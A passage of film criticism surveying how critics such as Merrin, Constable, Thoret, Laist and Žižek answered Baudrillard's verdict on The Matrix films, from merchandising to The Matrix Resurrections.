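In his defence of Baudrillard, published in August 2006, Merrin discusses the interview directly. He contrasts the film's sleepers, whom the machines hold captive, with Baudrillard's description of people today as "the double agents of the virtual". On this view, nobody has to force us into the machine. People walk down the street absorbed in their mobile phones, and computer users happily explore whatever a program allows, serving the machine's ends.

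Cypher, a double agent in the ordinary sense, knows what the Matrix is and asks to go back. The Wachowskis make him a traitor and an exception, but Merrin would see him as the normal case.

Merrin had already written about the film in "Did You Ever Eat Tasty Wheat?", an essay that the online film journal *Scope* posted on 2 August 2003, about six weeks after the interview. The passages Bryx and Rovira quote from it rely on Baudrillard's earlier work, not on what he told Lancelin. In them, Merrin says that the film's great revelation fades once the viewer leaves the cinema, while the models Baudrillard describes go on shaping everyday life. He also notes that Baudrillard had applied the word "matrix" to American cinema seventeen years before the Wachowskis' film.

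By 2006 Merrin could also cite *The Matrix Online*, a multiplayer game launched in 2005 that continued the story after the third film. Its players chose to plug into the Matrix, and according to Merrin the story required them to protect it. Advertisements for the game carried the line "the future of the matrix is in your hands". Merrin took the game as confirmation of Baudrillard's charge that the films add to the virtual world they claim to oppose.

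The game shows that people will willingly enter a simulated world when they know what it is and can log off, but not that they can no longer tell that world from their own. It also appeared six years after the first film, so it is better evidence of what Warner Bros. did with the story than of what the Wachowskis put in it.

### Merchandise and the charge of complicity

Chan adds evidence from 1999. The company Blinde made the characters' sunglasses, and replicas were soon on sale. Nokia released limited edition phones, and Heikki Norta, one of its marketing managers, said in a press release that its phones created "the vital link between the dream world and the reality". In the film, though, the crew needs a wired telephone to get out of the Matrix. In 2005 Atari released another game, *The Path of Neo*, with alternative endings and unseen footage.

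In a passage Rovira quotes from the 2003 essay, Merrin suggests that the real stars of the film are the clip-on shades, leather coats, machine guns and mobile phones. He says that viewers who identify with characters so dependent on equipment should perhaps be supporting the machines.

The merchandise is awkward for the Wachowskis mainly because the studio was selling the look of the Matrix, which is the prison in the film. Chan observes that the rebels wear designer sunglasses and stylish black clothes inside the Matrix and rags outside it, and that the posters show them as they look inside. This criticism is specific to how Warner Bros. sold this film and would not apply to every hit.

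Commercial success by itself is much weaker evidence, because a studio can make money from an attack on the system it belongs to even if the attack has an effect. That effect depends on what viewers made of the attack, and Chan insists that they are not "passive dupes". Rovira asks, without answering, whether a rebellion that helps to sell phones and flat-screen televisions is part of the system, as Zion was part of the Matrix.

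Herbrechter (2025), in *Theory in the Matrix*, the introduction to a 2006 essay collection, quotes the interview and agrees that the films are part of the problem they describe. He finds their picture of theory simplified and nostalgic, most obviously in their use of Baudrillard. But he distinguishes critique of "the system" from systematic critique, which he thinks requires close reading of the films and their marketing. Kimberly Barton, a contributor to the collection, disagrees with Baudrillard, arguing that *The Matrix* enlists its audience in freeing culture from the entertainment industry. Both accounts predict a large audience, so sales figures cannot show which is right.

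Baudrillard did not apply his charge against *The Matrix* evenly. Merrin concedes that Baudrillard's commitment to symbolic exchange led him to refuse to engage with any good that electronic media might do. Yet Baudrillard praised *The Truman Show* and *Minority Report*, which were also expensive Hollywood productions.

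## Critics who narrowed or refused Baudrillard's verdict, 2003 to the present

The film theorist Catherine Constable noticed a different inconsistency. In *Good example, bad philosophy*, the opening chapter of her book *Adapting Philosophy* (2009), she calls it "rather surprising" that Baudrillard judged the films by their fidelity to his work, since he had spent much of his career arguing that copies no longer depend on originals. Constable thinks the interview badly affected later criticism of the trilogy.

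Some critics, including Constable, reject the idea that *The Matrix* should be judged by its fidelity to Baudrillard's ideas. Others, chiefly the American critic Randy Laist, argue that the first film is closer to *Simulacra and Simulation* than Baudrillard allowed. A critic could hold both views, but only Laist's requires showing that Baudrillard misread the film.

### Fidelity as a test

Constable surveyed what philosophers had written about the trilogy and found that most treated it as an introduction to greater works. William Irwin, who edited *More Matrix and Philosophy*, wanted to bring readers from popular culture to philosophy, and one of his contributors, Lou Marinoff, called the film a bridge. Constable compares them with people who value film adaptations of classic novels because they send viewers to the books. By this standard, a film can be accurate only by being derivative,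 and any originality counts as an error.

Writers who use the film to start their own debates apply a different standard. Gregory Bassham reads its mixture of Christian, Buddhist and Hindu motifs as a theory that religious truth is scattered across many religions. He calls this theory "Neo-pluralism" and rejects it as incoherent and impossible to verify. Constable objects that neither approach can identify the films' own philosophical project.

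The Wachowskis gave her some support. In their introduction to the 2004 DVD set, they hoped the films might provoke "a little Socratic interaction". Each film came with one commentary by two sympathetic philosophers, Ken Wilber and Cornel West, and another by critics who disliked it. Directors who wanted to teach Baudrillard's doctrine correctly would have had little reason to include both. But the Wachowskis wrote the introduction after the interview, when it was also convenient to say they had only been asking questions.

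Constable compares how images function in Baudrillard's arguments and in the films. This method suits Baudrillard, who argues through images such as a rotting map and a replica cave. She concludes that the trilogy adapts *Simulacra and Simulation* into a distinct philosophical position. She thereby defends the films, but also concedes something to Baudrillard, who had said that the position wasn't his.

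Herbrechter had already asked whether critics can still speak of "applying" theory to a film that engages with theory itself. A group of French philosophers tried an alternative in *Matrix, machine philosophique*, published in 2003. In a joint interview, *Que reste-t-il de la pop’ philosophie ?*, two of them, Élie During and Patrice Maniglier, explained that they had used the film as the protocol for an experiment rather than trying to deliver "the" philosophy of the film. They took a feature of the story, tried it on a familiar philosophical problem, and watched whether the problem changed. They said the book could have been called *Matrix, practical exercises*.

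One exercise concerns scepticism. Sceptics traditionally ask how anyone can know that the external world is real, but During and Maniglier think the film poses a political problem rather than one about knowledge. Some people are plugged into the Matrix, some have left, and some would rather stay. These groups no longer share a definition of reality, which people need in order to act together. The exercise works only because the film keeps its two worlds apart, so the separation that Baudrillard found crude is useful here.

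Their interviewer pointed out that chapters on freedom or the gods in *The Matrix* looked rather conventional. They replied that writing about a classic theme need not mean merely illustrating it. Critics had also accused them of lending intellectual respectability to an entertainment industry product. They answered that people always come to philosophy for impure reasons, whether through the French writer Maurice Blanchot or through *The Matrix*.

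When the interviewer pressed During and Maniglier on the industry's hold over its audience, they declined to take a general position and asked whether they were supposed to be for or against alienation. They therefore left unanswered Baudrillard's charge that the film spreads what it denounces. Their method does not depend on his verdict, but it gives no reason to think the verdict false.

### Thoret on Cypher and the system

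The French film critic Jean-Baptiste Thoret argued against judging the trilogy by its fidelity to Baudrillard in a February 2005 essay, which the online journal Senses of Cinema published in English in 2011. He argues that those who praised the films as a faithful popular version of Baudrillard and those who condemned them as a distortion both wrongly assumed that a film cannot think "by itself". For Thoret, filmmakers who take up a philosopher's ideas become his co-authors, a term he borrows from Borges, and have the right to change or contradict those ideas.

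Thoret applies this to Cypher, whom Agent Smith addresses as "Reagan" when they arrange the betrayal. Cypher knows that his steak is unreal but cannot simply enjoy it anyway, so he insists that the machines wipe his memory of everything outside the Matrix. Thoret sees him as the ideal spectator of 1980s Hollywood. He argues that American cinema under President Reagan restored the optimism of the 1950s, and that audiences could enjoy it only by forgetting both the political films of the 1970s and the artificiality of what had replaced them.

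The script supports this better than Thoret shows, because Cypher also asks to return as someone important, "like an actor", and Reagan had been an actor. Baudrillard had written in *America* about Reagan's attempt to resurrect an earlier country. Thoret has therefore found one of Baudrillard's themes in a scene that Baudrillard did not discuss with Lancelin, and the theme doesn't depend on how the film treats simulation.

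Thoret also reads the trilogy as a history of ways to resist a system. He takes Zion to stand for the American counterculture of the 1960s, which fought from outside and in the open. Zion's methods fail, and only Neo's action inside enemy territory saves the city. Neo and Smith both work like viruses, using the system's own routes against it. For Thoret, Smith embodies reversibility through his endless copies.

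But Thoret does not argue that the trilogy is faithful to Baudrillard. He says the Matrix is a network with no centre to attack until *Reloaded*, when it suddenly acquires one, the circular room where Neo meets its designer. Thoret thinks the Wachowskis abandoned their own idea here and went back to an old American myth, the individual alone against the system. He is tempted to suppose that Zion is a simulation too, which would have left the system with no outside, but he does not base his reading on this.

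Thoret also accepts Baudrillard's point that nobody can depict a simulacrum. He writes that the trilogy's dialogue with Baudrillard would hold little interest if the films only illustrated the theory of simulation. His disagreement with Baudrillard is therefore about what matters in the films. Baudrillard told Lancelin that the Wachowskis had misunderstood him. Thoret can agree that they changed Baudrillard's ideas because he grants them the right to do so.

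### Laist and the audience of 1999

Laist (2011), in *Bullet-Time in Simulation City*, defends the first film in Baudrillard's own terms. He first concedes, in agreement with Gordon and Bryx, that the Platonic charge applies to Neo's story.

Laist then turns from Neo to the audience. The false city is an American city of 1999, so the first audiences saw their own present labelled as the simulation. Neo can leave it for the year 2199, but those viewers left the cinema for the same world they had just seen on screen. Felluga's similar reading left it unclear what Neo's waking in the pod would stand for in the viewers' lives. On Laist's account, nothing has to correspond to it, because the lack of an exit brings the viewers' position close to simulation as Baudrillard described it.

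Laist also questions how real the "real" world is in the first film. The crew talk about Zion, but the Wachowskis never show it. Near the end, Smith shoots Neo inside the Matrix, and Neo's heart stops on the ship. Trinity tells him he cannot be dead because she loves him, then kisses him, and he revives. Such a revival belongs in a fairy tale, but it happens in the supposedly real world. The scene is weaker evidence than Zion's absence, though, because a viewer can accept a miracle in a real place.

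Laist next argues that Baudrillard gave the interview with *Reloaded* in mind, and in that film Zion has docks, a council and a crowd dancing in a cavern. The interview partly supports this. Baudrillard named *Reloaded* when he complained about the lack of irony, and his example of life outside the Matrix was Zion, which the 1999 film does not show. But the first film already has the pods, the ship and the ruined earth, so even without Zion it has a world outside the Matrix, though a smaller one.

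Laist's last piece of evidence is Neo's hollow book, whose chapters are in the wrong order. He suggests that the Wachowskis may have altered it to admit that they were distorting Baudrillard. Joe Milutis, in *Making the World Safe for Fashionable Philosophy!*, instead calls the prop a joke about simulation, since its green cloth and gilt letters imitate the authority of a classic and there is nothing inside. His explanation is easier to believe than Laist's, because the hole already has a purpose in the plot as the place where Neo hides his disks. The misplaced chapter could be a pointer for viewers, as Rovira thought, or simply the page that a prop maker chose to leave in.

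The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek noticed features of the first film that support Laist better than the book does. In *The Truth of the Exaggerations*, he compares two speeches. Morpheus tells Neo that his lifelong feeling that something is wrong with the world is a sign that the world is false. Smith, in his speech about the failed first Matrix, says that suffering makes a world feel real. The same imperfection is therefore a sign both that the world is false and that it is real. Neo is in a similar position to Baudrillard's doctor, who can no longer learn anything from the symptoms, although Neo can check by waking up.

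Žižek also asks what Neo promises humanity in the last scene. Neo speaks of a world where anything is possible and then flies into the sky, but people can fly only while they remain plugged in. Outside, they would be miserable creatures on a ruined planet. In a passage reproduced on No Subject, an online encyclopedia of psychoanalysis, Žižek concludes that Neo offers a choice "between the two modes of illusion". Plato's freed prisoner does not return to the cave to teach the others to manipulate the shadows, so the ending is the best evidence in the 1999 film that the Wachowskis were not simply retelling Plato.

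Laist's reading of the viewer's experience doesn't answer the objection to the plot as a whole, and Laist doesn't claim that it does. Both the reading and the objection can be true. The reading still matters because Baudrillard judged the film by its effect on the world as well as by its plot, so he could hardly have called the audience irrelevant.

Viewers took different lessons from the film. In his 1999 essay *The Matrix, or, the Two Sides of Perversion*, Žižek recalls watching it in Slovenia beside a man who kept exclaiming that reality did not exist. Laist's argument depends on viewers reacting as he did, but many others took their lesson from the red pill. Niels Niessen's *Forget the Red Pill* (2022) traces the phrase from a 2007 blog post by the anti-democratic writer Curtis Yarvin, through a misogynist forum founded on Reddit in 2012, to believers in the QAnon conspiracy theory. All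 of them used it to mean waking up to a truth that others could not see.

These groups are not a fair sample of the audience, but they show a gap in Laist's argument. Viewers with no pod to wake up in can still believe there is a hidden truth behind their daily lives, and the film encourages that belief by showing one behind Neo's. Laist is right about the position the film puts its viewers in, but that doesn't mean they noticed it.

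### Žižek's guess and the third pill

In the same 1999 essay, Žižek wrote that the sequels would probably reveal "the desert of the real" to be the product of another matrix. The third film proved him wrong, though he had not hoped for another matrix. He thought an endless series of virtual worlds, each reflecting the others, was as much an ideological fantasy as a single true world behind the false one.

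Žižek's reasons come from the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who called the network of language, law and custom that organises people's experience the symbolic order, or the "big Other". Žižek says the Matrix is this big Other. He considers the Wachowskis' portrayal of it as a machine paranoid, because it implies that somebody controls it and that a person could reach what lies behind it. Lacan's Real is the gap that keeps reality from ever being complete or consistent, rather than a truer place, and people invent hidden worlds partly to cover up that gap.

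Žižek shares Baudrillard's objection to the film's true world outside the Matrix, but not his theory. He also applies the objection more consistently, asking whether the happy ending of *The Truman Show*, which Baudrillard praised, is "ideology" at its purest because it leads viewers to believe that a true reality lies just beyond the wall. His argument also counts against the idea, which attracted Felluga and Thoret, that a second matrix around Zion would have made the story more radical.

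In Sophie Fiennes's documentary *The Pervert's Guide to Cinema* (2006), Žižek turns down both of Morpheus's pills and asks for a third. He argues that the fictions people live by already structure their reality, so anyone who stripped them away would lose the reality too. The third pill would let him see the reality in the illusion itself. The factories in *Simulacra and Simulation* that produced nothing are a fair example, since their orders and accounts were fictions but their staff really lost their jobs.

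### *The Matrix Resurrections*

Lana Wachowski directed a fourth film, *The Matrix Resurrections* (2021), without her sister. Neo is back in the Matrix as the celebrated designer of a trilogy of computer games called *The Matrix*, and he takes blue pills prescribed by a therapist who secretly runs the simulation. Warner Bros. wants a fourth game. In a meeting about what made the originals work, one of Neo's colleagues calls the game a metaphor for capitalist exploitation.

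In his review of the film for The Philosophical Salon, Žižek wrote that its dialogue alludes to the theories on which the series was built, "Baudrillard, especially". He thought it ends with a boring postmodern idea, that there is no ultimate reality and people are free to rewrite the fictions that rule them. If he were right, Wachowski would have removed the Platonic exit that Baudrillard complained about. But Žižek admitted at the end of the review that he had not seen the film and had pieced it together from other people's reviews.

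Niessen found that The Matrix Resurrections still offers a way out of the simulation into a real world. Viewers are lost at first, as Neo is, but Wachowski soon uses colour to help them tell the two worlds apart. Scenes in the Matrix have a bluish glow, while red often marks the real world, including the strawberries that the free humans grow in Io, the city that has replaced Zion. Niessen uses this to question Constable's view that the series refuses any foundation such as "divinity or rationality". He agrees with Žižek's 1999 view that the Wachowskis had left their characters and viewers with a secure reality. On this point, the newer film supports Baudrillard's objection as much as the earlier ones did.

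*Resurrections* has the irony that Baudrillard found lacking in *Reloaded*, since its characters complain about the studio that is making them produce a sequel. He probably would not have been impressed, because Warner Bros. released the film, and he had told Lancelin in 2003 that the system builds false opposition into its own products.
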